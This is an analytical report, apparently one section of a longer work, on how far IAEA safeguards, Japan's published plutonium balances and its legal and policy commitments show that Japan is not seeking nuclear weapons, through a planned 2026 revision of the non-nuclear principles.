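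The South Korean case is weaker evidence about a government determined to hide something. South Korea itself disclosed the laser work, more than four years later, and the plutonium experiment had gone unreported for 22 years. The laser experiments also took place some months after South Korea signed the protocol, so signing alone did not stop them. Still, the experiments involved only milligrams of material in a laboratory, and a plant able to make enough for a bomb would be much harder to hide.

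### Japan's record since 1999

Japan proposed that the IAEA try out the new measures on its territory before the protocol took effect. The trials ran from March 1998 to December 1999, and the two sides used them to work out how to conduct visits and how much a plant could keep covered. Japan amended its nuclear regulation law in 1999 to carry out the protocol. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, it was the eighth state to ratify.

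Inspectors made their first visit under the protocol in November 2000 and had made 455 by the end of 2018, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, or about 25 a year. They also made 25 in each of 2024 and 2025. Nine in ten visits up to 2018 were general checks for undeclared material or activities. The others mostly followed up questions or took place at Japan's offer. Inspectors visited universities, among other places. The regulator notes that people visited to settle a question are often unfamiliar with safeguards and need a briefing beforehand.

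Several ministries contribute to the declarations. The economy ministry supplies trade information, and both the economy and education ministries report research that involves no nuclear material. Japan also voluntarily sends the IAEA translated abstracts of Japanese news articles every week and of scientific articles every month. The abstracts give analysts material from outside the official declarations, although a Japanese agency selects them.

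After some years of declarations and visits, the IAEA may draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities in a given year. It can do so only if its inspectors have seen no indication that anyone diverted declared material, and no indication of undeclared material or activities. The IAEA first drew this conclusion for Japan in June 2004, covering 2003. Japan had disclosed the 206 kg discrepancy at Tokai only seventeen months earlier, so the conclusion evidently doesn't require perfect accounting.

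The IAEA has drawn the conclusion for Japan every year since. In June 2026, when the board discussed the results for 2025, Japan welcomed the latest conclusion and called itself a "model state" of safeguards (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント(清水知足公使)(英語)*, 2026).

Of the 138 states that had both a protocol and full-scope safeguards in force, 75 received the broader conclusion for 2025, while the IAEA was still evaluating the other 63. The Nuclear Regulation Authority reported these figures to Japan's Atomic Energy Commission in *我が国における令和７年（２０２５年）の保障措置活動の実施結果及び国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表* (2026). Another 32 states without a protocol received only the narrower finding that their declared material had stayed in peaceful use. A state can also lose the broader conclusion through no fault of its own. The European Union regretted in its *EU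 Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) that the IAEA had again been unable to draw it for Ukraine, where the war keeps inspectors from verifying some material.

The reliability of a "no indication" finding depends on how thorough the search was. In Japan the search is extensive, so the finding carries some weight, but it is a judgment by the IAEA's staff and could be wrong.

### Fewer inspections, at less predictable times

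The broader conclusion also allowed the IAEA to move Japan to integrated safeguards, with fewer routine checks and more random ones. For example, inspectors used to check spent fuel at reactors about every three months, but once the IAEA is satisfied that a country has no hidden reprocessing plant, it can allow up to a year to detect a loss.

The agency phased in the new arrangement from September 2004, starting with ordinary reactors that use no MOX fuel, research reactors and spent-fuel stores. Uranium fuel plants and reactors that use MOX followed in 2005, Rokkasho and the Tokai site in 2008, and the last small users in January 2011. Japan was the first country with a large nuclear industry to make the change.

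Inspectors announce the random visits at short notice. Under a fixed timetable, an operator planning a theft knows when nobody will come. Random visits remove that certainty, so fewer inspections can still deter theft. At plants that make uranium fuel or handle plutonium, operators also regularly submit data through an electronic "mailbox", so they have to commit to their figures before they know whether an inspector is about to check them.

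The regulator says the savings have come especially at ordinary reactors and uranium fuel plants. Japan still accounts for more than 20 per cent of the person-days the IAEA spends on inspection worldwide, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's briefing for plant operators, *保障措置実施に係る事業者連絡会* (2026). That share is only a little lower, if at all, than the power companies' estimate from about 2005. The regulator expects the work to grow once Rokkasho opens. It upgraded its safeguards office in July 2025 and added seven inspector posts over two fiscal years.

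### Why Japan went early

Japan gave its reasons in *Working Paper submitted by Japan* (2003), written for a meeting of NPT members. It said it had concluded the protocol "to ensure transparency of its nuclear related activities", and cited the protocol, its safeguards agreement and its 1955 law as evidence that it did not intend to possess nuclear weapons. It also argued that states with more advanced nuclear technology have a greater responsibility to be transparent, and called on other states with fuel-cycle technology, including Iran, to conclude protocols too. Japan could hardly have asked this of others without first accepting the protocol itself.

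The Japan Atomic Energy Agency, which runs much of the country's nuclear research, lists ratifying the protocol among Japan's efforts to "win the trust" of others. It connects the transparency measures of those years with the expansion of plutonium use and a series of nuclear accidents. Oba (2015), in *Japan-ASEAN Challenges for Nuclear Nonproliferation and Nuclear Security*, likewise explains Japan's record with the IAEA as a way to avoid suspicion that it planned to become a nuclear weapons power. Japan also had a more practical interest, because it was the most inspected country in the world and had the most to gain if the protocol led to lighter routine inspections. Japan's 2003 paper does not give this as a reason.

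The protocol can't have been a great burden for Japan, even allowing for the paperwork and the foreign ministry's time. Japan already had inspectors in all its nuclear plants and a staff used to dealing with them. In 2025 its regulator's inspectors spent 40 person-days on complementary access, while Japan's inspectors as a whole spent 1,954 on ordinary inspections.

Accepting the protocol was little burden for Japan, but it is still evidence that Japan has no secret enrichment plant. People who study signalling ask whether a dishonest state would find the same signal harder to send, and a state with something hidden would find the protocol harder to accept. South Korea had to choose between disclosing its experiments and risking that inspectors' swipe samples would reveal them. A Japan with a secret enrichment plant would have faced the same choice every year since 1999. Acceptance is also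 stronger evidence because states could refuse, as Brazil, which enriches uranium, long did.

This argument does not address the most common suspicion about Japan, which is that it is hedging by keeping the option to build a bomb. A hedging Japan would not need a secret plant, because it could legally preserve that option with declared plutonium, licensed plants and trained engineers. It could sign the protocol as easily as a Japan with no interest in weapons, and the yearly safeguards conclusions about it would look the same. The 2003 paper therefore claimed too much when it offered the protocol as proof of intent. The protocol limits the ways Japan could secretly prepare a bomb, but it does not show whether Japan wants the option of building one.

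### Warheads, rockets and intentions

The protocol requires states to tell the IAEA about their fuel-cycle research, which its text defines as work on areas such as conversion, enrichment, fuel, reactors and reprocessing. This definition excludes work on the explosives that compress a bomb's core and computer modelling of the explosion. A team could therefore test an implosion design using a heavy metal such as tungsten in place of plutonium without having to declare anything. Safeguards would apply if the team used plutonium or turned it into metal, but inspectors would still have to find the workshop or notice that material was missing.

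Delivery systems are outside the IAEA's mandate too. Japan builds solid-fuel rockets to launch satellites, and these have obvious military uses, but the agency has no authority to examine them. Nor can it investigate whether a country's armed forces are training to use nuclear weapons. Levite and Dalton note that the Security Council can widen the mandate in a particular case, as it did for Iraq in 1991. Otherwise the agency can report what material it has found, whether it believes something is undeclared, and whether the state is cooperating, but it cannot directly confirm that a weapons programme exists. Its director general has sometimes gone further in personal statements that put the findings in context.

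Levite and Dalton add that safeguards can strengthen the position of a state near the nuclear threshold. When inspectors confirm that none of a state's fissile material is missing, they also confirm that the state has the material and acquired it legally. Levite and Dalton's main example is Iran, but the reasoning applies to any large stock. The IAEA's accounting for Japan's 9.9 tonnes of domestic plutonium can reassure some readers that none is missing while worrying others about the size of the stock.

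No protocol can verify intent, partly because intentions change. Oba says safeguards fail against determined states because they need the state's cooperation and because the decision to build weapons depends on political will. Japan has cooperated for decades, but its political will depends on Japanese voters and governments, and the IAEA cannot measure it.

### Three more tests

Levite and Dalton propose that analysts add three tests to the IAEA's checks for correctness and completeness.

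- Compatibility asks whether the scale and timing of an activity fit the peaceful purpose that the state gives for it, and whether it makes commercial or scientific sense.
- Cohesion asks whether separate activities fit together into a known route to a weapon.
- Consistency asks whether a programme has the ordinary features of civilian nuclear work, such as rules on safety, security, environmental protection and liability.

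Their approach is to start by assuming that peaceful nuclear work is legitimate, then look for activity that is inconsistent with it. Analysts would examine a state's policy, military and delivery systems as well as its fissile material, and would look for patterns, since a single suspicious activity proves little.

Japan would probably get mixed results. It does worst on compatibility, because it holds tonnes of separated plutonium that it has been slow to use, and it is finishing a plant at Rokkasho to extract more. It does well on consistency, because a government in a hurry for bomb material would be unlikely to let a safety regulator delay that plant for years over its earthquake design. On cohesion, Japan has the plutonium and the rockets, but Levite and Dalton found little public evidence of active plans to combine them into a weapon.

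The proposal's main weakness is that each of these verdicts is a matter of judgment. The IAEA can count plutonium to the kilogram, but there is no agreed measure of how much reprocessing is too much for a country that wants energy security. The agency has no mandate to run all three tests, so intelligence services and independent scholars would have to do it. Analysts in Beijing and Washington could apply the tests to Japan and reach opposite conclusions, each with some evidence.

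## What do Japan's published plutonium balances show, and what do they leave out?

Each year Japan's Cabinet Office publishes a balance of the country's separated plutonium, which analysts can use to start judging whether Japan has more than its peaceful plans can explain. The balance records, to the nearest kilogram, where the plutonium is, how much arrived, how much reactors burned, and how much the stocktaking failed to find. This is a good deal more than any international rule requires. The balance contains much less information about future use. Power companies plan to use about 1.4 of Japan's 44.4 tonnes in the next three fiscal years, and they have yet to explain how they would turn the rest into fuel.

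### A promise, then a yearly account

Since 1991, Japan has had a policy of holding no surplus plutonium, though the wording has changed. Under the long-term nuclear plan in force in 2005, Japan would hold no surplus plutonium without a purpose. The government now describes the policy as "not possessing plutonium without specific purposes". Neither version sets a quantity or a deadline.

The yearly accounts began in 1994. That February, nine countries began talks on making plutonium use more transparent: the five nuclear-armed members of the NPT, plus Japan, Germany, Belgium and Switzerland. In December 1997 they adopted the Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium, which the IAEA circulated to its members as INFCIRC/549, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998). The Guidelines are not based on a treaty. Each government sent the IAEA a note setting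 out the same text as its own national policy, so no other government can enforce it.

A government that follows the Guidelines publishes a one-page form each year showing its unirradiated civilian plutonium. The form has four lines: plutonium in stores at reprocessing plants, in the course of manufacture, in finished but unused fuel, and held anywhere else. Governments round each line to the nearest 100 kg. They also estimate the plutonium in their spent fuel, to the nearest tonne, and occasionally describe their plans. The Guidelines mention "the importance of balancing supply and demand" and allow for "reasonable working stocks", but set no figure for either. They give the IAEA no power to check the declarations, although in Japan's case the agency inspects the same material under safeguards.

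Figures on the form are rounded in units of 100 kg, about twelve significant quantities, so they can show the direction of a country's plutonium policy but would not reveal a theft.

### The balance for 2025

Japan publishes the form, along with much more information than it covers. The table below rearranges the domestic balance that the Cabinet Office published in August 2026. All figures are in kilograms, and the last column adds up the small entries, which the Cabinet Office gives only by type of site.

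| | Reprocessing plants | Fuel fabrication plant | Reactors and research sites | All Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock on 1 January 2025 | 3,784 | 3,908 | 941 | 8,634 |
| Arrivals | 0 | 0 | +1,283 | +1,283 |
| Loaded into reactors and irradiated | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Moved to the waste account | −1.0 | – | – | −1.0 |
| Moved back from the waste account | +0.9 | – | – | +0.9 |
| Radioactive decay | −0.5 | −1.8 | 0.0 | −2.3 |
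| Material unaccounted for (MUF) | −3.2 | +0.5 | – | −2.7 |
| Stock on 31 December 2025 | 3,781 | 3,907 | 2,224 | 9,911 |

The columns add up to within a kilogram, and rounding explains the rest.

Nearly all of the change came from one shipment of 32 MOX fuel assemblies, which arrived from France in November 2025 for Kansai Electric's Takahama power station. The assemblies contained 1,283 kg of plutonium, about 40 kg or five significant quantities each. The shipment raised the unused plutonium at commercial reactor sites from 418 kg to 1,700 kg. The stock in France fell by 1,291 kg, which is the shipment plus a few kilograms lost to decay.

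The Cabinet Office also breaks down each category. Of the 3,907 kg at the fuel fabrication plant, which belongs to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, 3,267 kg is mostly powder and 640 kg is in finished assemblies. Another 411 kg is fuel for the agency's two fast reactors, Joyo and the abandoned Monju. A footnote lists 141 kg in radioactive waste and similar forms, which Japan regards as unrecoverable for now and does not count in the stock. That is more than seventeen significant quantities, though it would be hard to use in those forms.

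The Cabinet Office puts Japan's total plutonium, at home and abroad, at 44.4 tonnes for both 2024 and 2025. The unrounded total fell by 34 kg, almost entirely through decay. No reactor in Japan began burning new MOX fuel in either year.

### Minus 3.2 kilograms

A shortfall normally gives a positive figure for material unaccounted for (MUF), but in Japan's published table a minus sign means that the stock went down. The −3.2 kg therefore means that staff at the reprocessing plants found 3.2 kg less plutonium than the books showed, and the +0.5 kg means that staff at the fabrication plant found 0.5 kg more.

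The 3.2 kg shortfall is two-fifths of a significant quantity and less than a tenth of one per cent of the stock at those plants. It is probably harmless, but the Cabinet Office does not publish the measurement uncertainty, σ, so an outsider can't tell whether the shortfall is within the normal range of measurement error. The figure also combines two sites, the closed plant at Tokai and the unfinished one at Rokkasho, so a gain at one could partly offset a larger loss at the other.

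Part of the "unaccounted for" plutonium may be decay that nobody had yet entered in the books. Nearly all the loss from decay is of plutonium-241, which is fissile, so decay reduces the total stock and its fissile part by about the same amount. In Britain, for instance, the Japanese stock fell by 20 kg in 2025 and its fissile part by 21 kg, with the extra kilogram due to rounding. At the reprocessing plants in Japan, both fell by about 4 kg. Plutonium there is only 65 per cent fissile, so if 3.2 kg of the ordinary mixture had gone missing, the fissile part should have fallen by less than 3 kg. This is weak evidence because the figures are rounded to the kilogram, and the Cabinet Office itself gives only the usual general causes of MUF.

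Japan publishes its plutonium balance in August for the previous calendar year, far too late to meet the inspectors' one-month goal for detecting a diversion. The balance is meant to let other governments and researchers see how the stock is changing and check whether Japan's account of it is consistent.

### Japan's entry and China's

On the form in the Guidelines, Japan reported that at the end of 2025 it held 3.8 tonnes of plutonium in stores at reprocessing plants, 3.3 tonnes in manufacture, 2.8 tonnes in unused fuel and 0.1 tonnes elsewhere, with another 34.5 tonnes abroad. Japan also publishes the material unaccounted for (MUF), the decay, the fissile content and how much each power company holds, none of which the form includes.

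The Cabinet Office lists Japan's figure alongside those of the other eight countries. At the end of 2024 Britain held 140.9 tonnes of unirradiated civilian plutonium, France 113.7, Russia 66.1, the United States 49.4 and Japan 8.6. This comparison makes Japan look somewhat better because it counts plutonium by location rather than ownership. Britain's figure includes 21.7 tonnes that belong to Japanese companies. The Cabinet Office does give Japan's full total of 44.4 tonnes on the first page of its report.

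China's entry is "Unreported". China still reported 0.04 tonnes for the end of 2016, according to a table in Nippon.com's *Japan Moves to Reduce Plutonium Reserves Amid International Concern*. In its 1997 note to the IAEA, China agreed to publish its plans and its holdings of unirradiated plutonium, but not the estimate for spent fuel that most of the other countries accepted. Its failure to report separated plutonium is therefore hard to reconcile with the note. One missing year proves little, since the American figures for the end of 2023 were also missing when the IAEA published that year's set, and the next year's figures appeared. But China's figures have been missing for longer, and China has been one of the loudest critics of Japan's plutonium.

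### The fuel that was neither in stock nor in use

Japan's own record also has a gap. On 9–12 March 2011, Kyushu Electric loaded fresh MOX fuel containing 640 kg of plutonium into reactor 3 at its Genkai power station. The Fukushima accident began on 11 March, and the reactor never started up with that fuel. The company removed it, unused, in March 2013.

The Japan Atomic Energy Commission, which then compiled the balance, counted plutonium as stock only until an operator loaded it into a reactor. It listed 640 kg as "loaded" in 2011, and that amount dropped out of the stock figures for 2011 and 2012 and out of Japan's declarations to the IAEA under the Guidelines. This left 80 significant quantities of plutonium in no category. Masafumi Takubo, a researcher who runs a nuclear information website and is a member of the International Panel on Fissile Materials, pointed this out in 2014, according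 to the panel's *An error in Japan's civilian plutonium declarations* (2014).

The Japan Times (2014) reported that the Commission at first defended the omission, insisting that fuel inside a reactor is "being used" and so exempt from the reporting requirement. This was consistent with the Commission's own definition, but the definition was bad because fresh fuel in an idle reactor is no harder to turn into a bomb than fresh fuel in storage. China publicly demanded an explanation. That September the Commission put the 640 kg back, bringing the stock for the end of 2013 to 47,145 kg, 2,904 kg more than a year earlier. Most of the rest of the increase was plutonium that British plants had separated for Japanese customers.

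The omission was in a voluntary declaration, separate from the accounts that operators file for safeguards, so it isn't evidence that inspectors had lost track of the fuel. The Commission did not hide the loading, so an outsider could notice that something was wrong. The Cabinet Office now counts unirradiated MOX fuel as stock even when it is inside a reactor, and Japan's version of the IAEA form has an added phrase to the same effect.

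### Fewer columns than before

Checks of this kind have also become harder. The Commission used to list Japan's two reprocessing operators, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency and Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, in separate columns and show how much plutonium was at each stage of the process. Since the balance for the end of 2022, it has combined the two in one line. Matsukubo, who writes for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Tokyo group that opposes nuclear power, complained about the change in *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory*. He concedes that little plutonium has moved lately, but expects the figures to become more obscure once Rokkasho runs and more reactors burn MOX.

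For now, readers can still work out most of the old detail. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Research and Development Purpose Plutonium Utilization Plan* (2026) lists 3.6 tonnes of the agency's own plutonium and, in a footnote, about 1.0 tonne more that the agency holds for power companies, for a total of 4.6 tonnes. The agency's fabrication plant, fast reactors and research sites hold 4.4 tonnes, which leaves roughly 0.2 tonnes for its old reprocessing plant at Tokai. The other 3.6 tonnes of the 3,781 kg must then be at Rokkasho. This method is accurate only to about a tenth of a tonne, or a dozen significant quantities.

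Matsukubo's criticism is about the trend in Japan's reporting, and it holds even though the Cabinet Office still publishes more than the Guidelines require. Accounting will be weakest at Rokkasho, and the present format would show that plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) only in a total combined with Tokai's. Japan could easily restore the separate columns, ideally before Rokkasho opens.

### The 2018 pledge

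Japan's 2003 plutonium principles set no limit on the size of the stock. In July 2018, partly under pressure from Washington, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission replaced them with a short document that promised a reduction for the first time. Under *The Basic Principles on Japan's Utilization of Plutonium* (2018), Japan "will reduce the size of its plutonium stockpile", which "is not to increase from the current level". The stock was then 47.3 tonnes.

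The Commission listed five measures. The government would approve only as much reprocessing as reactors needed for MOX fuel, and would instruct operators to minimise the plutonium waiting between reprocessing and use in reactors. Power companies would help each other reduce the plutonium stocks held abroad. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency would consider every option for its research plutonium, including disposal, if it had no concrete plan to use it soon. The fifth measure was more storage space for spent fuel, which reduces the pressure to reprocess it.

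The Commission also asked the power companies and the agency to publish a plan each year showing who owns how much plutonium and what it is for. The previous policy had asked for such plans too. During the review that led to the 2018 document, a representative of the power companies' federation told the Commission that the companies would submit one when the completion of Rokkasho became more certain, according to JAIF, the nuclear industry's association. Since the policy changed, the companies have published plans, and the Commission reviews them.

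How has the stock moved since? The figures below are in tonnes.

| | In Japan | In Britain | In France | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2013 | 10.8 | 20.0 | 16.3 | 47.1 |
| End of 2017 | 10.5 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 47.3 |
| End of 2023 | 8.6 | 21.7 | 14.1 | 44.5 |
| End of 2025 | 9.9 | 21.7 | 12.8 | 44.4 |
| March 2027, forecast | | | | 43.7 |
| March 2028, forecast | | | | 43.6 |
| March 2029, forecast | | | | up to 45.0 |

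Japan has kept its promise so far, in that its plutonium stock is 2.9 tonnes, or 6 per cent, smaller than when the Commission made the promise. But almost all of the fall came before the end of 2023. The Cabinet Office's *The Status Report of Plutonium Management in Japan* (2025) and its successor show that reactors took in 631 kg of new plutonium in 2023 and none in the next two years. Japan's stock in Britain is half a tonne larger than in 2017.

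The forecasts come from the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's March review (2026). Takahama is due to take in about 0.7 tonnes of plutonium in each of fiscal 2026 and 2027, but none in fiscal 2028. If Rokkasho opens on time, it will add up to 0.6 tonnes in fiscal 2027 and 1.4 tonnes in fiscal 2028. The stock could therefore be larger by March 2029 than it is today. The Commission calls this increase temporary, because plutonium from Rokkasho will take about four years to go through the new MOX plant and reach a power station.

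Whether Japan can keep its promise depends partly on what "the current level" means. If it means the 47.3 tonnes of 2018, Japan will have about 2.3 tonnes of room left in March 2029. If Rokkasho then extracts 1.4 tonnes in fiscal 2029, no more than the year before, and the planned 3.2 tonnes in fiscal 2030, the stock will exceed 47.3 tonnes by March 2031 unless reactors burn at least 2.3 tonnes in those two years. The new MOX plant is not due to start making fuel until fiscal 2030. Further delays at Rokkasho would make the promise easier to keep, because less plutonium would be extracted.

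Suzuki and Takubo (2018), in *Japan's new policy on its plutonium stockpile*, called the policy a step in the right direction. They pointed out, however, that the economy ministry can limit how much plutonium Rokkasho separates but has no legal power to make companies burn it faster than the plant produces it. They also objected that the Commission had promised to keep working stocks to a "minimum" without defining it. Events have since borne out their doubt that the MOX plant would open only a year after Rokkasho. The Commission, too, lacks power over the companies, so in 2026 it "strongly requests" that they use more plutonium and publish longer plans that separate the stock at home from the stock abroad.

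Japan does control reprocessing, as defenders can point out. If the economy ministry let Rokkasho separate only as much plutonium as reactors had already burned, the stock could not grow. But the approved figures for the next few years allow separation to run ahead of use, on the expectation that use will catch up.

### What counts as a purpose

Nearly half of Japan's plutonium is in Britain, and this is the hardest part to reconcile with the policy. The Cabinet Office says plutonium held abroad is unlikely to cause concern because, as a rule, it will be made into MOX fuel overseas and sent to Japanese reactors. But Suzuki and Takubo noted in 2018 that Britain had no plant to make MOX fuel. Companies can swap ownership so that one with a suitable reactor uses plutonium that another holds in France, but a swap leaves the amount in Britain unchanged. That amount has sometimes grown without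 new reprocessing. In 2017 Britain allocated another 393 kg to Japan after recalculating who owned what, according to CNIC's *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory* for that year.

Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority offered to take over foreign-owned plutonium stored in the country, and by January 2017 Britain had taken over 8.5 tonnes. Suzuki and Takubo thought such a deal would suit both countries, and it would also avoid shipping the plutonium to Japan. The Commission did not mention the offer in its 2018 principles or its 2026 review. Accepting it would have cut Japan's stock by almost half, but it would also have meant admitting that much of the plutonium Japanese companies had paid to separate was of no use to them.

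The research plutonium raises the same doubt on a smaller scale. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency says its 3.6 tonnes are for research with the fast reactor Joyo, which it expects to use about 0.1 tonnes a year in normal running. At that rate the stock would last about 36 years. The agency lists the amounts it will use in each of the next three years as undecided, because Joyo is still waiting for regulatory approval. The policy seems to require only that the plutonium have a stated purpose.

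The Associated Press (2018) wrote that the promise "increasingly sounds empty" because so few reactors were burning plutonium. Japan has a reasonable excuse for part of this, since the Fukushima accident shut reactors that were supposed to use the fuel. This explains why the stock became so large, but it is a weaker defence of separating more plutonium.

In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Aiming for reduction in plutonium stocks and adoption of new international norms* (2019), a working group that included several former officials considered four definitions of "excess" plutonium: plutonium beyond reasonable working stocks, plutonium with no plan for use within about three years, whatever the owners declare excess, or the whole stock. If the owners decide, the excess may well be zero. Under the three-year rule, about 43 of the 44.4 tonnes are excess, because the plans published in February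 2026 would have reactors take in only 1.4 tonnes.

The group preferred the first definition, with the Japanese government setting the size of a reasonable working stock after consulting IAEA experts. Japan would place all plutonium above that level in the agency's custody and could take it back once it had a confirmed plan to use it. Outside experts would assess the plan. Reprocessing would go ahead only at a controlled pace until the excess was gone. Under the present policy, Japan alone decides what counts as a purpose for its plutonium, and other governments can see only the result in the published balance.

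## How binding are the three non-nuclear principles?

Japan's promise not to possess nuclear weapons, produce them or let anyone bring them into the country is a policy, which a cabinet can change without a vote in the Diet, Japan's parliament. A 1955 statute and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) separately prohibit a Japanese bomb by law. Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, has long wanted to relax the ban on bringing weapons in, and her government is considering an exception for emergencies. On 2 December 2026, ministers were still working on the new text.

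### Law, treaty and policy

The three principles have a weaker legal basis than the Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955 and the NPT. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato stated them to the lower house's budget committee on 11 December 1967 and linked them to Japan's "Peace Constitution", according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Three Non-Nuclear Principles*. In 1968 he described them as one of four pillars of nuclear policy, alongside disarmament, reliance on American deterrence and civilian nuclear power. Umebayashi's *Global Nuclear Disarmament and Northeast Asia Security* (2004) quotes the minutes, which record some members shouting that Sato was lying.

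The lower house endorsed the principles in a resolution in November 1971, and the Diet has reaffirmed them several times since. Such a resolution carries political weight but imposes no legal duty on the cabinet. Yasuo Fukuda, the government's chief spokesman in 2002, said the principles were "just like the Constitution" but added that they too might be amended, according to Japan Press' *Three Non-nuclear Principles have been confirmed by successive governments as 'national policy'*. Governments have also been wary of turning the principles into law, which Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *History of Hiroshima* interprets as a wish to keep the nuclear option open. In 1959, before the principles existed, a Foreign Ministry paper had already warned that a non-nuclear declaration could reduce Japan's flexibility, according to The Japan Times' *no nuke policy ruled out years before declaration*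 (2008).

| Commitment | What it rules out | What it would take to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution, Article 9, as the government reads it | Forces beyond the minimum needed for self-defence | Two-thirds of both houses and a referendum, or a new reading by the cabinet |
| NPT | Making or acquiring nuclear weapons | Three months' notice of withdrawal |
| Atomic Energy Basic Act | Non-peaceful uses of nuclear energy | An ordinary majority in the Diet |
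| Three non-nuclear principles | Possessing, producing or admitting nuclear weapons | A cabinet decision |

The bans on possessing and producing nuclear weapons repeat what the NPT already requires, so dropping them would not make a Japanese bomb legal. The ban on introduction goes further than the treaty, which does not stop a non-nuclear member from hosting an ally's nuclear weapons. The United States keeps nuclear bombs in several European countries on that understanding. In Japan only the policy prevents this, and the government proposes to loosen the ban on introduction.

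Even the Basic Act leaves the meaning of "peaceful" open to argument. In 1965 the government told the Diet that the armed forces could not use nuclear propulsion while it was still uncommon in ordinary shipping, which left room for a different answer if that changed. The question has returned because the junior ruling party wants Japan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Some members of the government's expert panel want preparations to start at once, since preparing the reactor, the design and the crews would take more than ten years, according to Sekai Nippo's *日本堅守の盾* (2026). Others think it is too early to decide.

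### What the constitution allows

Article 9 renounces war and the maintenance of "war potential". Governments have long taken it to permit the minimum force needed for self-defence. According to the Defence Ministry's 2024 white paper, this limit applies to Japan's military strength as a whole, and the permitted level can change with the international situation and military technology. Weapons useful only for devastating another country are always forbidden. The Cabinet Legislation Bureau's sample Diet answers give intercontinental missiles and long-range bombers as examples, and add that other weapons are not automatically unconstitutional.

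This reading of the constitution does not put nuclear weapons in a special category. Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi told the Diet in 1957 that the constitution did not necessarily rule out all of them, and later governments kept to that view. In 1970 the defence minister, Yasuhiro Nakasone, said he thought "offensive, strategic" nuclear weapons were forbidden, according to slides from a symposium held by Okinawa Prefecture (2023). A short-range nuclear weapon for use against an invading force could therefore be lawful in theory, although no government has proposed one.

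Kiichi Miyazawa, foreign minister in the mid-1970s, said the NPT had deprived this interpretation of "substantive meaning". That is true as long as Japan remains a member. If it left, the constitution would be a weaker barrier than most people assume, because the cabinet could also change how it reads Article 9, as it did in 2014 to let Japan help defend its allies.

### The studies of the late 1960s

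While Sato was announcing the principles, his government was studying what a bomb would involve. China had tested its first nuclear device in 1964, and Japan had to decide whether to sign the NPT. The Cabinet Research Office, the government's small intelligence staff, commissioned a study from academics, who reported on technology and cost in 1968 and on strategy and diplomacy in 1970.

The academics concluded that Japan could make a few plutonium bombs fairly easily, but that a force able to deter China or the Soviet Union would be much harder to build. They advised against trying, because most of Japan's people and industry were packed into a small area that a handful of hydrogen bombs could destroy. A Japanese bomb would also alarm neighbouring countries, damage relations with Washington and meet strong opposition at home. The public learned of the study only in 1994. Kurosawa (2004) recalls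 in *日本の非核政策と核武装論* that for decades mainly foreign experts discussed Japanese nuclear weapons, because the subject was taboo in Japan.

Foreign Ministry officials were less categorical. A planning paper of September 1969 accepted a policy of not possessing nuclear weapons, but advised Japan always to keep "the economic and technological potential" to produce them and to let nothing restrict that potential. *Japan one step from crossing nuclear red line* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the paper and calls this an undeclared fourth principle. The article is a polemic, but the quotation comes from Japan's declassified files.

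The 1969 paper recommends hedging, under the definition used here. But it was advice from officials, and it does not show that any cabinet adopted the advice or that the later plutonium programme followed from it. The academics' study is better evidence of why Japan did not build nuclear weapons. Its reasons were mostly practical, and the Defense Agency came to a similar view in 1995. These reasons can last a long time, but they depend on circumstances, including Japan's confidence in American protection.

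### Secret understandings about American ships

The ban on bringing nuclear weapons into Japan has the worst record of the three. When Japan and the United States revised their security treaty in 1960, Washington agreed to consult Tokyo before bringing any in. A secret "record of discussion" exempted port calls and transit by American ships and aircraft. Japanese governments nevertheless told the Diet for decades that no nuclear weapons could have entered, because Washington had never asked for consultations. American forces probably brought them in routinely until at least the 1980s, according to Shimbun Akahata's *「緊急時」核持ち込み容認* (2026). Akahata is the newspaper of the Japanese Communist Party, which campaigned against the secret arrangement for years.

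Sato himself made a second secret commitment in November 1969, while negotiating the return of Okinawa from American rule. He signed a minute with President Richard Nixon promising that Japan would agree if the United States needed to bring nuclear weapons back to the island in a great emergency. He had stated the principles less than two years earlier, and he shared the 1974 Nobel Peace Prize for them. "The World and Japan" Database, a public archive at the University of Tokyo, now lists the minute.

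The Democratic Party of Japan ordered an inquiry after it won power in 2009. A panel of scholars reported in March 2010 that there had been a tacit agreement on port calls. Japanese officials had known that Washington did not count a visiting ship carrying nuclear weapons as "introduction", and had chosen not to challenge that interpretation. The panel was more cautious about the Okinawa minute, because Sato had kept his copy at home and apparently did not tell his successors about it.

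By then, port calls by nuclear-armed ships had stopped, since the United States had taken nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines in the early 1990s. Japan and the United States still disagree about what "introduction" means. A former Japanese diplomat told the Asahi Shimbun that Washington continues to hold that a port call is not introduction, according to Segye Ilbo's *日 핵무기 반입 허용 나서나* (2026). The disagreement could soon matter again, because the United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile for submarines, and Congress wants a limited number in service by September 2032. Submarines carrying it could call at the American base at Yokosuka, south of Tokyo.

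On 17 March 2010, days after the panel reported, Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada told a Diet committee that if Japan's safety in a crisis depended on a temporary visit by a nuclear-armed American ship, the government of the day would have to stake its survival on a decision and explain it to the public. Later governments adopted his answer. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, who is from Hiroshima, repeated it in March 2022 while promising to uphold the principles, as Yamamoto, a reporter for a Hiroshima newspaper, noted at the time. Some officials now talk of "2.5 non-nuclear principles".

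### The revision, from November 2025 to December 2026

Japan's current National Security Strategy, adopted in December 2022, describes adherence to the principles as a basic policy that will not change. Takaichi, then a minister, asked for the word "uphold" to be removed, but the matter was outside her portfolio and she failed. In a 2024 book she wrote that banning the introduction of nuclear weapons into Japan was unrealistic for a country that relies on American ones. When she became prime minister, her Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) replaced its old coalition partner, Komeito, with the more hawkish Japan Innovation Party. The two parties agreed to bring forward the revision of the strategy and two related defence documents, previously expected in 2027.

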